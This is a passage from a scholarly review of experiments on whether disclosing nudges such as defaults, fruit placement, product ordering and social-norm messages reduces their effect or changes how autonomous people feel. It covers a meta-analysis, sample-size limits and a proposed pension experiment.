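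The group then tested the parts of the message separately. This time participants believed that accepting the default meant working longer than they were paid for, although the researchers did not make anyone do the extra work. More people accepted the default when told which choice it was meant to encourage or what larger purpose it served. Explaining how defaults affect people in general did not increase acceptance. Participants thought it was fair of the researchers to tell them this but found it the least persuasive explanation, and Paunov suggests that the two reactions may have cancelled each other out.

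In De Marco and Douglas's terms, the helpful messages conveyed nudger facts, while the unhelpful one conveyed an effect fact. The donation experiments loosely fit this pattern. In Rotterdam, students gave least when a message mentioned only the default's influence, and the disclosure that reduced gifts to UNICEF emphasized how powerful defaults are. Comparing these experiments is risky because their stakes and participants also differed. If the pattern held, it would still help officials, because Michaelsen's proposal for dealing with manipulation requires telling people that a nudge is present and what it is for. It would be a difficulty for anyone who thinks people should also know how the nudge works on them.

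Paunov uses these ideas to explain why earlier researchers found no benefit. He says that the advance-directive disclosure described the experiment more than the default's purpose, and that an €8 donation was more than most students would consider. Both points are plausible, and the second is consistent with the Rotterdam control group, where no student gave between €6 and €9. He also objects that participants in the social-network experiment could not tell whether the network or the researchers were making the disclosure. But this objection cannot explain all of Steffel and colleagues' results. Their landlord explained his default in the first person and even said that he wanted to be honest. Tenants who heard this before choosing took no more upgrades than those who heard it afterwards.

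Stating a default's purpose also gives people a reason to choose the option, so the statement could itself act as a nudge. To test whether the default still had an effect, Paunov, Wänke and Vogel gave some participants the information without preselecting an option. The default and the information each raised compliance, and their effects added together. Explaining why an option is worth choosing may therefore provide part of the advantage of a disclosed default over a silent one, even when no option is preselected.

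Disclosure may be less persuasive when the law requires it. In two later experiments with 364 respondents in total, people chose the default significantly more often when its disclosure was voluntary than when it was mandated. A government that made every company disclose its defaults could therefore remove the impression of frankness that seems to make disclosure work. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments on disclosure, but an official cannot predict from an average over many messages how people will receive her own.

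Paunov limits his predictions to defaults that promote some wider good and burden people no more than they find acceptable. He does not expect disclosure to help a plainly self-serving choice architect, and it reduced sales in Steffel and colleagues' luxury flat example. A pension provider could probably explain a default with low fees and lose few customers. If the default were its most expensive fund, an honest explanation might well lead customers to leave, which would be better for them.

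## What happens when people are told about framing, placement or social norms

An employee who reads about a pension default and does nothing still ends up in the default fund. Most other nudges have no such fallback, because a diner has to pick a dish and a patient has to give the surgeon an answer. In a summary of the 2019 working paper *To Follow Or Not To Follow The Herd?*, Elena Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Jaroslaw Kantorowicz argue that different nudges work through different psychological mechanisms, so findings about defaults can't be generalised to other nudges. Researchers have tested disclosure much less often with these other nudges, and Michaelsen lists only a handful of experiments, on social norms, moral appeals, product placement, the order of a list and the prominence of information.

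### Frames and anchors

Michaelsen's overview includes no experiment in which researchers disclosed a gain or loss frame. A surgeon would disclose such a frame by quoting the survival rate and saying that she had chosen it over the death rate. The overview also includes no experiment on *anchoring*, in which a number seen first, such as a charity's suggested donation, influences later judgements. The gap matters because Hansen and Jespersen made their strictest demand, explicit consent to the particular nudge, for the wording of surgical risks.

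It is also hard to disclose a frame without removing it. Once the surgeon admits to choosing one wording of a statistic over another, the patient has both versions in mind. If the framing effect then disappeared, a researcher couldn't tell whether the warning or the second version was responsible. A vaguer warning, that the wording of statistics can influence people, would leave the frame in place, but the patient would have to work out the other version for herself. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that careful thought did not protect people from framing, which suggests that such a warning might not help much. However, they encouraged people to think and did not warn them about a particular frame.

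If a charity suggests a €50 donation as an anchor, there is no opposite version it could print beside it. A donor who learns that the suggestion was meant to raise her gift still doesn't know what she would have given otherwise. Bruns and colleagues mention anchoring as one possible mechanism behind default effects, so some experiments on disclosed defaults may also have tested disclosed anchors. But those experiments cannot separate the effect of the number from the effects of inertia or an implied recommendation.

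### Fruit beside the till

There is more direct evidence about food placement, the example that led Bovens to doubt whether open nudges would work. In a field experiment at a train station, published in 2016, Floor Kroese, David Marchiori and Denise de Ridder put healthy products at the cash register and moved the unhealthy snacks there elsewhere in the shop. According to Marchiori et al. (2017), this nearly doubled sales of healthy food over a week. Michaelsen reports that disclosing the nudge made no detectable difference.

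Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues (2019), in *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, tried something similar at a food counter in a Dutch hospital whose customers were mostly staff. The fruit was normally at the back, out of customers' reach. After a week of ordinary sales, the researchers moved it to the front beside the cashier for five days, then put it back for four weeks. In the seventh week they moved it to the front again and added a small sign that read "We help you make healthy choices".

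The table shows how many pieces of fruit and items of confectionery were sold, with averages for the middle four weeks. The last two columns are calculated from the shop's sales records.

| Week | Fruit | Confectionery | Fruit as a share of the two | Fruit per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the nudge | 90 | 142 | 39% | 6.1 |
| Fruit at the front | 156 | 132 | 54% | 7.5 |
| Fruit at the back again | 113 | 100 | 53% | 9.2 |
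| Fruit at the front, with the sign | 164 | 137 | 54% | 10.5 |

Fruit sold about equally well with and without the sign, and Cheung and colleagues concluded that disclosure had not interfered with the nudge. However, this result is hard to interpret because fruit kept its larger share even in the middle four weeks, when customers could no longer reach it. Perhaps the nudge had started a habit, or perhaps something unrelated, such as the time of year, was making fruit more popular. Either way, fruit might have kept its share in the seventh week without any nudge, in which case the nudge had no effect for the sign to weaken.

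The weekly counts are inconclusive. Fruit sales had fallen back to 90 by the sixth week and rose to 164 when the fruit and the sign appeared, which suggests that the nudge was working again, but confectionery sales also rose, from 82 to 137. The counter was also much busier in some weeks than in others, with 20,921 transactions in the first nudge week compared with 14,698 the week before. Relative to all transactions, fruit sold better in the weeks when it was at the back than in its first week at the front, which would be surprising if placement were the main influence.

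There was no second shop for comparison, and the shop recorded only total sales. The statistical test treated each sale as independent, although the same nurse may have bought an apple every day.

*From Silos to Synthesis* (Harnischmacher, 2026) reports that two nudges in a study of how people moved around a campus also affected later choices made without a nudge, so a lasting habit is at least possible. In a shop during the Covid-19 pandemic, Harnischmacher found that an openly recognisable nudge to keep customers apart worked better than standard cues but wore off over time. A disclosed nudge that works for five days might not work for a year, although the same could be true of an undisclosed one.

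The hospital sign also disclosed very little. It stated a purpose but, unlike Bovens's imagined billboard, did not mention that anyone had moved the fruit. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not check whether customers read the sign. Their experiment therefore shows that a friendly sentence about health did not visibly reduce fruit sales, but it does not show that Bovens's billboard wouldn't reduce them.

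A placement nudge might still work when customers are given a fuller explanation, because moving fruit to the front makes it easier to get even if they know why it is there. Disclosure might weaken the effect more when a placement works only by drawing attention.

Cheung and colleagues tried two other nudges in the same weeks and put the same sign beside them in the seventh week. They put healthier bread rolls in a separate container with a green-checked cloth and a picture of a wheat field. Sales of the rolls rose from 291 to 318, and then to 327 with the sign, but their share compared with croissants did not change significantly. They also labelled a yoghurt shake "Bestselling choice!" The shop sold seven of these shakes in the week before the nudge, six with the label and eight with the label and sign. Michaelsen counts this as a case in which disclosure had no influence, but the numbers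 are too small to show whether it had any.

The yoghurt label also appears to have been untrue. In the week before the nudge, the shop sold 117 yoghurt cups and seven shakes. The sign about healthy choices revealed the label's purpose but not that its claim was false. An official who had to defend this nudge to customers in any detail would have had to admit that the claim was false, whatever happened to sales.

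### Products ordered by carbon footprint

In a larger trial, researchers told shoppers what the choice architect had done as well as why. In *Testing the impact of overt and covert ordering interventions on sustainable consumption* (2023), Zhuo, Ratajczak and colleagues tested whether people would choose greener food if an online supermarket listed it first. They had reason to expect an effect, because in an earlier experiment with a simulated online supermarket, listing foods from least to most saturated fat had reduced the share of energy that came from saturated fat from 25.7 to 20.7 per cent.

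According to the Food Standards Agency's full report of the trial (2023), 1,842 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland shopped for a meal for two on an imitation supermarket website. They had £30 and chose one of six products in each of six categories, such as soup, pizza and ice cream. They could enter a draw in which ten people would receive the food they had chosen and any money left over. Only 53 per cent entered, so the choices had no consequences for almost half of the participants.

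One group saw the products in random order. The other two groups, 1,219 people in total, saw the products with the smallest carbon footprint first. One of these two groups also saw a notice at the top of every page, which said that the list ran from the most to the least environmentally sustainable product "to make it easier for you to choose a more sustainable product". In De Marco and Douglas's terms, the notice gave shoppers the environmental fact and part of the nudger fact. It did not tell them that people may be more likely to choose what they see first.

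People chose one of the three greener products in a category 59.5 per cent of the time when the order was random, 58.8 per cent when the greener products came first without a notice, and 59.6 per cent when they came first with a notice. Putting the greener products first therefore had no detectable effect, even without a notice. In the random group, products at the top of the list were no more popular than those at the bottom. Reviewers sometimes list the trial among the experiments in which disclosure did not reduce a nudge's effect, but it cannot show whether disclosure weakens an ordering nudge that works.

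The experiment also provides evidence about whether people notice disclosures. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone how the products had been ordered. Among those shown the notice on six successive pages, only 19.5 per cent correctly chose "by sustainability", and more thought the order was random. In each of the other groups, less than 4 per cent answered correctly. Of those shown the six notices, 34 per cent of desktop users gave the right answer, but only 14 per cent of phone users did, and most participants used phones.

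Among people shown the notice, those who correctly answered that sustainability determined the order had about 24 per cent higher odds of choosing a greener product than the rest. This may be because people who care about the environment are more likely to read a notice about it and would have chosen greener products anyway, so getting more people to read the notice might not change their choices. A similar difference in the group that saw no notice supports this explanation. The few people there who guessed that sustainability determined the order had about 25 per cent higher odds of choosing a greener product, although the difference was not statistically significant because so few people guessed correctly.

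### Telling people what others choose

A *social norm nudge* tells people what others do or approve of, to encourage them to do it too. The 2019 working paper gives the example of telling taxpayers that most people have already paid, which increases compliance. Such a message is necessarily visible, but people may not realise that someone chose it to influence them.

Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, asked online participants to choose between lotteries and used a norm message about other people's behaviour to steer them towards the one with the higher risk and the higher possible payoff. Some participants also read a disclosure explaining how social norms work and why the researchers were using one. The norm message made people more likely to choose the risky lottery, but the disclosure reduced this effect.

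Both results held only for men. Among women the norm message had no positive effect that disclosure could reduce. According to Bruns and colleagues, the main comparison included 370 people in the United Kingdom, and the finding comes only from the men among them. Researchers who divide a sample into groups after the fact are more likely to find a difference by chance, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that disclosure affects men and women differently.

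Other experiments on norms found no such loss. When Gråd and colleagues encouraged people to give to charity, disclosure weakened the default but had no detectable influence on the effect of a social norm message or a moral appeal. Each comparison involved slightly more than 300 people, too few to rule out a modest loss. In a 2022 study of people's intentions to get vaccinated, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and two colleagues disclosed a norm message and two other nudges. Disclosure made no difference, but the nudges had not increased intentions even without it, so the study, like the supermarket trial, can't show whether disclosure weakens a nudge that works.

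In the working-paper summary, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz conclude from their result that governments should use a nudge only if it stays effective once people know about it. They argue that if people keep following a nudge after it is disclosed, this signals that they don't object to it. If people stop, the nudge no longer works, and using it secretly would be illegitimate, so the government has no good reason to use it.

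This rule is close to Kant's test, and it is simple to apply when a nudge either keeps working or stops working once it is disclosed. But people may also keep following a nudge because they don't know how to correct for it, as Steffel and colleagues' tenants apparently did. Under the rule, the supermarket notice would also have counted as disclosure, although four out of five people who saw it could not identify the order of the list. Supporters could reply that the notice didn't qualify, since the rule requires "meaningful transparency". A government would then have to test whether people understood the disclosure as well as whether they still complied.

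### Nudges that push against what people want

One explanation for the different results is that disclosure matters more when a nudge pushes people away from what they want. Many hospital staff presumably wanted to eat more fruit, so a sign about healthy choices gave them no reason to resist. Someone who prefers the safer lottery has good reason to ignore what other people chose once she learns why the researchers mentioned it. Ivanković and Engelen made a similar argument, that people abandon a disclosed nudge because it leads away from their own goals. This explanation also fits Steffel and colleagues' finding that fewer people took luxury upgrades when the landlord explained his default.

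In the charity experiment, the default, the norm message and the moral appeal all encouraged people to give up the same 50 cents, yet disclosure weakened only the default. If a conflict with the person's own interests determined whether disclosure weakens a nudge, it should have weakened all three. Gråd and colleagues' explanation, that people find a default harder to recognise as an attempt at influence, fits these results better. But it does not explain the lottery result, where disclosure weakened a norm message that was in plain view.

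The content of the disclosures could explain why the lottery and fruit results differed. The lottery disclosure explained how norms influence people, while the hospital sign only offered help. In Paunov's experiments with defaults, explaining the psychology was also less persuasive than explaining the purpose. Knowing how a norm message works may also make it seem less informative. A listener who is told what other people chose may infer that those people know something. She has less reason to infer this once she learns that the speaker picked the fact because people tend to copy one another.

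The lottery and fruit experiments also differed in the kind of nudge, the setting and the stakes, and neither measured what people had wanted beforehand. The supermarket trial came closer, because its questionnaire asked participants how concerned they were about the environment. Neither the nudge nor the notice had detectably different effects on more and less concerned participants. But this is weak evidence about conflicting aims, because the order influenced nobody and most people missed the notice.

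To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask people whether they wanted to eat more fruit, wait a few weeks, and then randomly assign them to a shop with either fruit or chocolate beside the till. Half of each group would see a sign explaining the placement and its purpose, with only the product name differing between shops. If the effect of disclosure depends on whether a nudge conflicts with people's own aims, the sign should reduce chocolate sales most among those who had said they wanted to eat more fruit.

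## What the combined evidence can and cannot show

Many experiments on disclosed nudges had too few participants to detect a modest loss. A *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate, can partly make up for this. In 2025, Bruns and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments that compared a nudge with and without a message about it. They took 117 effects from 23 publications that had appeared by July 2024, with 15,855 participants in all. Of these effects, 55 concern what people chose and 62 concern perceptions and intentions.

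### A small average gain

Bruns and colleagues measure each effect with *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically differ from one another, with a small adjustment for small samples. Here a g of zero means disclosure made no difference, and a positive g means more people did what the nudge encouraged when a message told them about it.

For the 55 effects on choices, g was 0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.23. If about half of people choose an option under an undisclosed nudge, disclosure would raise that share by roughly 6 percentage points, with an interval from less than one point to about 11. Taken at face value, this result contradicts Bovens, since disclosure slightly strengthened the nudges' effect.

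However, smaller experiments tended to find larger gains. This can happen when researchers publish small experiments mainly if the findings are striking. Bruns and colleagues tried three corrections for this bias, which gave very different results.

| Analysis of effects on choices | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Trend by standard error | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
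| Trend by squared standard error | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

The two trend corrections use how results change as experiments get more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find. Both estimates are close to zero. The selection model instead estimates how likely significant and non-significant results are to be published, and adjusts the average accordingly. This adjustment usually lowers the average, but here it more than tripled the average because the model implied that significant results were missing.

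Researchers in this field may have been unusually willing to publish null results, because a finding that disclosure does no harm is welcome. But a selection model can also go wrong when there are a few very large gains and many effects near zero. Bruns and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of model did better than the alternatives when results varied widely. Results vary widely here too, with about 83 per cent of the variation in the effects on choices beyond what chance would produce. The corrections differ so much that nobody knows how large the average gain is, or whether there is one.

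The gain also disappears in the experiments best suited to testing whether disclosure weakens a nudge, which are those that include a group given no nudge. Without such a group, a researcher cannot tell whether the nudge had any effect to weaken, and in the online supermarket trial it had none. When Bruns and colleagues used only the experiments with a no-nudge group, they found no significant difference between the effects of disclosed and undisclosed nudges. There were fewer of these experiments, so the analysis could have missed a small real gain.

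An earlier draft, *‘Fear of the Light’?* by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, found no difference either. It covered 19 publications up to September 2022 and estimated g at 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.18. It pooled choices with attitudes, which the final version separates, so the change may not be due only to the newer experiments. A result whose statistical significance can change with which studies are included and how outcomes are grouped is weak support for telling officials that disclosure will make their nudges work better.

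The average also depends on which experiments went into it. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, or 88 per cent. Bruns and colleagues count only two field studies, both at the Dutch hospital food counter. Their list does not include the advance-directive experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which a warning reduced the default effect by about 40 per cent.

Most of the gain comes from a mixed group of topics labelled "other", where g was 0.23. For environmental, health and charitable choices, it was between 0.01 and 0.05. The difference between topics was not statistically significant, but Bruns and colleagues plausibly suggest that it arose because several of the experiments under "other" used disclosures that asked people outright to help the researchers. Paunov, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also co-wrote the publications behind 11 of the 55 effects on choices, and all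 11 are in the "other" group.

### When the message is a second nudge

Michaelsen identifies six problems with these experiments, and pooling the results cannot remove them because most of the experiments share several. One is that researchers mean different things by transparency. He cites a literature survey that found messages disclosing nine different aspects of a nudge, so a single average covers quite different treatments. Another is that surveys of attitudes often compare a default with an information campaign, so they cannot show whether people prefer openness or simply prefer information. The other four directly concern whether a disclosed nudge still works.

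A message about a nudge can itself persuade people to comply. Michaelsen calls a nudge combined with such a message a "double nudge", and an experiment in Paunov's thesis shows how powerful the message can be. He and his colleagues asked 256 people online to choose one of several studies of different lengths to take part in. Everyone knew they would be paid for five minutes, whichever study they chose. The researchers wanted them to choose the one lasting five to seven minutes. They preselected it for half of the participants, and half saw a message about it. The table gives the share who chose it.

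| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing preselected | 17% | 68% |
| Five to seven minutes preselected | 64% | 91% |

The message alone had a slightly larger effect than the default alone. Participants read that by choosing this option "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". The message does not mention a default, so it could also be shown to people who had none. It is an appeal for help, and it falls short of Michaelsen's standard for preventing manipulation because it states a purpose without revealing that a nudge is present.

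The default added 47 points to compliance without the message and only 23 points with it. An official who looked only at the bottom row would see compliance rise from 64 to 91 per cent and conclude that disclosure had strengthened the default. Paunov treats the effects of the default and the message as independent because the message did not significantly change the default's effect measured in odds, although the effect halved in percentage points. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a default can add at most 32 points when 68 per cent of people choose the option without it.

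So the same four numbers can support the claim that disclosure helped, that it made no difference to the default, or that it halved the default's effect. An experiment that only compares a disclosed default with an undisclosed one cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Paunov added the group that saw the message without a default because his team's earlier experiments had no such group.

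### Pleasing the researcher

A *demand effect* is a change in behaviour caused by participants doing what they think the researcher wants. Michaelsen considers it a serious risk here because in almost all the experiments with real choices, the researcher is also the choice architect. A disclosure that clarifies what the choice architect recommends therefore also clarifies what the researcher hopes to see. Often the nudge is meant to get people to do extra unpaid work for the researcher, and participants on online panels need the researcher's approval to get paid.

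*The effect of transparency on the temporal spillover effect of default nudges* (van Rookhuijzen, de Vet and Adriaanse, 2023) reports two large experiments of this kind. About 2,500 people could choose between a seven-minute survey and a twelve-minute one for the same pay, and were told that the longer one would help researchers improve future surveys. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 95 per cent for their earlier work on the platform, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with researchers.

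In the first experiment, 41 per cent chose the longer survey without a default, 45 per cent when it was the default, and 57 per cent when a message pointed out the default and its purpose. The figures in the second experiment were 37, 49 and 55 per cent. Only in the first experiment did significantly more people choose the longer survey with the disclosed default than with the undisclosed one. Van Rookhuijzen and her colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt an implicit demand to comply, which the message may have increased.

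Participants faced the same choice again the next day, with no default and no message. Those who had seen the disclosed default were still the most likely to take the longer survey. In the two experiments, 47 and 48 per cent of them took it, compared with 35 and 34 per cent of people who had never had a default. The effect therefore lasted to the second day, but this does not rule out a demand effect, because the request came from the same researchers and most people repeated their earlier choice.

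There is some evidence that participants do more than follow instructions. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) checked what people had understood in their experiments on voluntary and mandated disclosure. In the second experiment, 84 per cent of those who read the voluntary message and 80 per cent of those who read the mandated one could identify the purpose of the default. Although both groups therefore knew about equally well what the researchers wanted, 71 per cent of the voluntary group kept the default, compared with 53 per cent of the mandated group.

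If participants were only trying to satisfy the researchers, the two messages should have worked about equally well. Some participants apparently appreciated the frankness, but a volunteered explanation may also feel more like a personal request and so be harder to refuse. An experiment with a pension provider or a local council could better separate these two effects, because the organisation would not be grading participants' work.

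### Small stakes

Most participants had little to lose, since they gave up a few minutes or a few cents, or only imagined their choice. Michaelsen singles out the Rotterdam experiment, with its default gift of €8 out of €10, as having comparatively high stakes. Someone who doesn't mind learning that a researcher steered her into five extra minutes of questions might react very differently to learning that her pension choice was steered too.

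Small stakes can also preserve a default effect because opting out may not seem worth the effort, even to someone who has understood the message. The bias need not run in this direction. When a decision matters a great deal, people may have firm views that neither a default nor a disclosure will change. Loewenstein and colleagues suspected this of the volunteers who chose between comfort and a longer life.

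Michaelsen also points out that experimenters have nearly always disclosed nudges through a message from the choice architect. Such a message is obviously deliberate. People might react worse if they noticed a nudge themselves and concluded that they weren't meant to know about it. A ministry that tries to keep a nudge quiet runs this risk, and these experiments provide little evidence about how large it is.

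### Told about a nudge but not aware of it

Researchers have seldom checked whether their disclosures changed what people knew. When they have, often no more than about half of participants could correctly answer simple questions about the message, as in the online supermarket experiment. If people miss the message, the disclosed nudge is nearly the same treatment as the undisclosed one, so the results are unlikely to differ much.

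The two treatments can also be alike because people notice the nudge without being told. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues found that 88 per cent of participants in their first experiment and 85 per cent in their second knew that an option had been preselected, and reading a disclosure made no significant difference. People could still learn the purpose of the preselection from the messages. In the second experiment, half of those who saw no disclosure picked the right purpose from four possible answers. Michaelsen cites a study of students in which 71 per cent noticed an undisclosed default. *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are susceptible to nudges, suggests that defaults may still work when disclosed because people were already more aware of them than critics assumed.

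Michaelsen reports that, in the experiments on longer surveys, about a third of participants noticed the default without a message and almost 60 per cent noticed it with one. We can use these figures to work out what an experiment would find if Bovens were completely right about the individual chooser.

Suppose a default raises the share of people choosing an option by 15 percentage points among those who do not notice it, and has no effect on those who do. Without a disclosure, two thirds of people do not notice the default, so the measured effect is 10 points. With a disclosure, 40 per cent still do not notice, so the measured effect is 6 points. Awareness eliminates the default's effect completely, but the measured effect falls by only 4 points because the disclosure made only about a quarter of the participants newly aware.

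A drop of 4 points is hard to detect. Suppose the researcher uses the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding the drop if it is real. If about half of people choose the option, the number she needs in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04² = 2,450.

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The two factors of 0.5 reflect how much yes-or-no choices vary when people are evenly split, and 0.04 is the drop. Because the drop is squared, detecting a drop half as large would take four times as many people.

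No experiment in the meta-analysis comes close to this. The largest comparison, in the supermarket trial, had 1,219 people in total, or about 610 per group. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues had about 420 per group and would have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a 4-point drop. They could reliably detect only a drop of nearly 10 points, the whole default effect in this illustration. A typical comparison in the meta-analysis has about 200 people in total and would detect a 4-point drop less than one time in ten.

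The illustration does not describe those experiments, where the disclosed default did better than the undisclosed one. But a message that also acts as an appeal can hide a loss in the default's own effect. If the message in the illustration had added 6 points of its own, the disclosed default would have appeared to add 12 points, compared with 10 for the undisclosed default, even though the default itself had lost 40 per cent of its effect.

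Pooling should help with small samples, and the uncorrected meta-analysis seems to rule out the 4-point loss in the illustration, which corresponds to a g of about −0.08 and is below the uncorrected interval. But both intervals from the trend corrections include that value. So if small experiments with striking results have inflated the average, the combined evidence is compatible with the loss.

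The assumption that noticing a default cancels its effect is deliberately extreme, and probably false for most defaults. Michaelsen mentions a few experiments in which people who were aware of a nudge behaved much like people who were not. Such comparisons are useful but not decisive, because researchers can't randomly assign who takes in a message, and people who read messages carefully may also care more about the choice.

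### What officials may conclude from "no loss"

An official can reasonably conclude that honestly disclosing an ordinary default is unlikely to make compliance collapse, at least where people have no strong objection to the default's aim. Michaelsen argues that if disclosure made people strongly object to nudges, so many trials would have shown some sign of it. That argument is fair for the choices researchers have tested, but applying it to the wording of surgical risks, or to a default that costs people a lot of money, would be much riskier.

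The official also has to decide whether she is asking about a nudge that is disclosed or one that is also understood. If she wants to predict registrations after adding a line to the donor form, she needs to know the effect of the disclosed nudge, because she will print the line whether or not applicants read it. An experiment in which half of the participants skip the message may then be a realistic guide. The same experiment is a weak test of Bovens's conjecture, which was about people who know what is happening to them. It also does little to address Hausman and Welch's concern about people's control over their own choices, since a message that people skip does not restore that control.

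Confusing the two could lead to bad policy. If regulators allowed any nudge that kept working after disclosure, they would reward choice architects for writing disclosures that nobody takes in. Paunov and colleagues observe that mandated transparency online already tends to consist of long, convoluted legal text. A company could pass the test with such text and keep its default effect, unless regulators also checked whether people had understood it.

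### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would need a choice architect other than the researcher and a decision that people care about. Suppose a pension provider asks new employees, as part of a longer questionnaire, how much they would like to save. A few weeks later, it asks them to choose between paying 5 and 8 per cent of their salary into their pension. Before choosing, everyone reads the same recommendation of the higher rate, with the provider's reasons. One group has nothing preselected. A second group has the higher rate preselected. A third group also has the higher rate preselected, but reads that the provider did this because people tend to stay with whatever is already selected.

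Everyone gets the recommendation, so it cannot explain a difference between the second and third groups. The first group shows whether the default has an effect that disclosure could reduce. The disclosure's frankness might still persuade some people, but that would be an effect of telling them about the default.

Before the experiment starts, the provider should test drafts of the disclosure on other people until nearly all of them can say what the provider preselected and why. This would help more than recruiting a larger sample. In the earlier illustration, a message that made 90 per cent of people notice the default would reduce the default's effect from 10 points to 1.5, and the researchers could detect that drop with about 540 people in each group instead of 2,450. They should also keep everyone in the analysis, including those who misunderstood the disclosure. Michaelsen warns that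 if researchers remove people from one group for failing a question that only that group was asked, the groups are no longer comparable.

Colleagues would compare their forms, so the provider might have to assign whole firms to a group, which would require many more participants. The result would apply only to this kind of default, so framing and food placement would need separate experiments.

But the answers would be much more informative than another comparison of five-minute surveys. Suppose that 60 per cent of employees took the higher rate with the undisclosed default, and that a disclosure they understood reduced this to the level of the group without a default. Bovens would then be right about this default. The earlier questionnaire would help show whether the employees who switched to 5 per cent had wanted to save less from the start, or had given up a rate that suited them because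 they disliked being steered.

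## Whether disclosure changes how people judge being nudged

A nudge can work just as well after disclosure and still annoy people. Critics demanded openness because they thought people had grounds to object to hidden steering, so it matters whether disclosure removes that objection. In surveys, people say they prefer open influences to hidden ones. But in experiments, people who were nudged without disclosure mostly felt fine about it, so disclosure could do little to improve how they felt.

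### What people say in surveys

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, surveyed 2,775 people in the United States and Canada. Most respondents imagined choosing between two employers, one of which ran a programme to help staff make better decisions. In the version about food, some read that this employer had moved unhealthy snacks to a less convenient place in the cafeteria, while others read that it displayed the nutritional content of all the food. The survey described the first programme as working subconsciously and the second consciously.

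In scenarios about eating, shopping, exercise and investing, respondents found the employer more attractive when its programme worked consciously than when its influence was hidden. A scenario about productivity at work did not show this preference. The difference was modest. For food, the average ratings on a nine-point scale were 6.8 for the conscious programme and 6.3 for the hidden one. Both are above the midpoint, so even the hidden influence seems to have made the job more appealing.

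These results leave out everyone who disagreed with the survey's description of the programme. Half of those who read about a subconscious influence rated it as more conscious than subconscious, and 17 per cent of the other group made the opposite judgement. Dropping them partly undoes the random assignment, because the remaining groups may differ in other ways. When Felsen and colleagues included everyone, the preference for the conscious programme was no longer significant for food, though it remained for shopping, exercise and investing.

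Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, found much larger differences. They asked 800 Americans about five pairs of policies. In each pair, one policy set a default and the other provided information to encourage the same behaviour. The table shows the percentage who supported each policy.

| Aim of the policy | Default | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a basic medical plan | 57 | 88 |
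| Saving for retirement | 57 | 88 |
| Paying credit card bills in full | 41 | 82 |
| Becoming an organ donor | 39 | 82 |
| Reusing hotel towels | 61 | 82 |

Respondents also rated the defaults as more threatening to their autonomy, at 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.9 for information.

Michaelsen's objection that people may simply prefer information applies here, so this result may not reflect a preference for openness. Someone might prefer a leaflet about organ donation to a default that registers her as a donor, because a leaflet cannot register her by accident. That reason would still hold if the form explained the default in large print. The survey also described every default plainly, so respondents were not comparing a hidden policy with an open one. To measure the effect of openness alone, a survey would have to describe the same default with and without a disclosure.

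The hotel question comes closest to doing this. In both versions, the hotel washes towels only if guests put them on the floor. In one version the government makes the hotel adopt this default, while in the other it makes the hotel tell guests about it. Support was 21 points higher for the second version, the smallest gap of the five. Some of that difference may reflect a preference for openness, but the versions also differ in what the government imposes on the hotel.

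Jung and Mellers also had each respondent rate both policies in a pair, whereas Felsen and colleagues showed each person only one programme in their main survey. This may partly explain why their results differ so much. *Are nudges getting a fair shot?* (2020) reports that people strongly prefer traditional policies to nudges when they judge the two together, but much less strongly when they judge them separately.

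Being able to compare versions also affects how people judge disclosed defaults. In three experiments with 1,915 participants, *Are Default Nudges Deemed Fairer When They Are More Transparent?* (2020) found that people considered a default fairer with a disclosure when they could compare it with an undisclosed version. An applicant at the licensing counter can't make that comparison because they see only one form.

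### How people feel after a nudge

People who answer a survey don't have to make the choices it describes. *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021) reports an online study with 905 participants that used two kinds of disclosure. People in every group reported high autonomy, high satisfaction with their choice and little pressure to choose the nudged option, and neither kind of disclosure made a difference to these ratings.

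The same researchers compared imagined nudges with real ones in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*. They invited some people to volunteer for a longer questionnaire and asked others to imagine receiving the invitation. Earlier research had found that people expect nudges to reduce their autonomy, but Wachner and colleagues found no such effect among people who experienced a real nudge, whether or not they received an explanation. Surveys may therefore overstate how much people mind being nudged.

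Michaelsen and two colleagues tested the same question in three experiments with 2,083 participants in total. In the first, 290 people imagined moving into a flat and chose between standard versions of ten appliances and green ones that raised the rent. They ended up with an average of 6.8 green appliances when green was the default and 3.4 when standard was. Afterwards, they rated how far they had been in control of their decisions and had made them deliberately. The averages were 7.9 and 7.6 out of 9, not a statistically significant difference.

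The second experiment repeated the task with 606 people. Half of them first read a message explaining how the format of the choice might influence them and in which direction. The message had no detectable effect on how autonomous or satisfied they felt, or on their sense that the format threatened their freedom of choice.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave 1,187 people a real bonus of 20 cents, which they could keep or donate to hurricane relief. When donating was the default, 44 per cent donated, compared with 26 per cent when keeping the money was the default. This time disclosure slightly reduced average felt autonomy (7.84 with disclosure, 7.99 without it) and slightly increased perceived threat to freedom (2.85 with disclosure, 2.51 without it).

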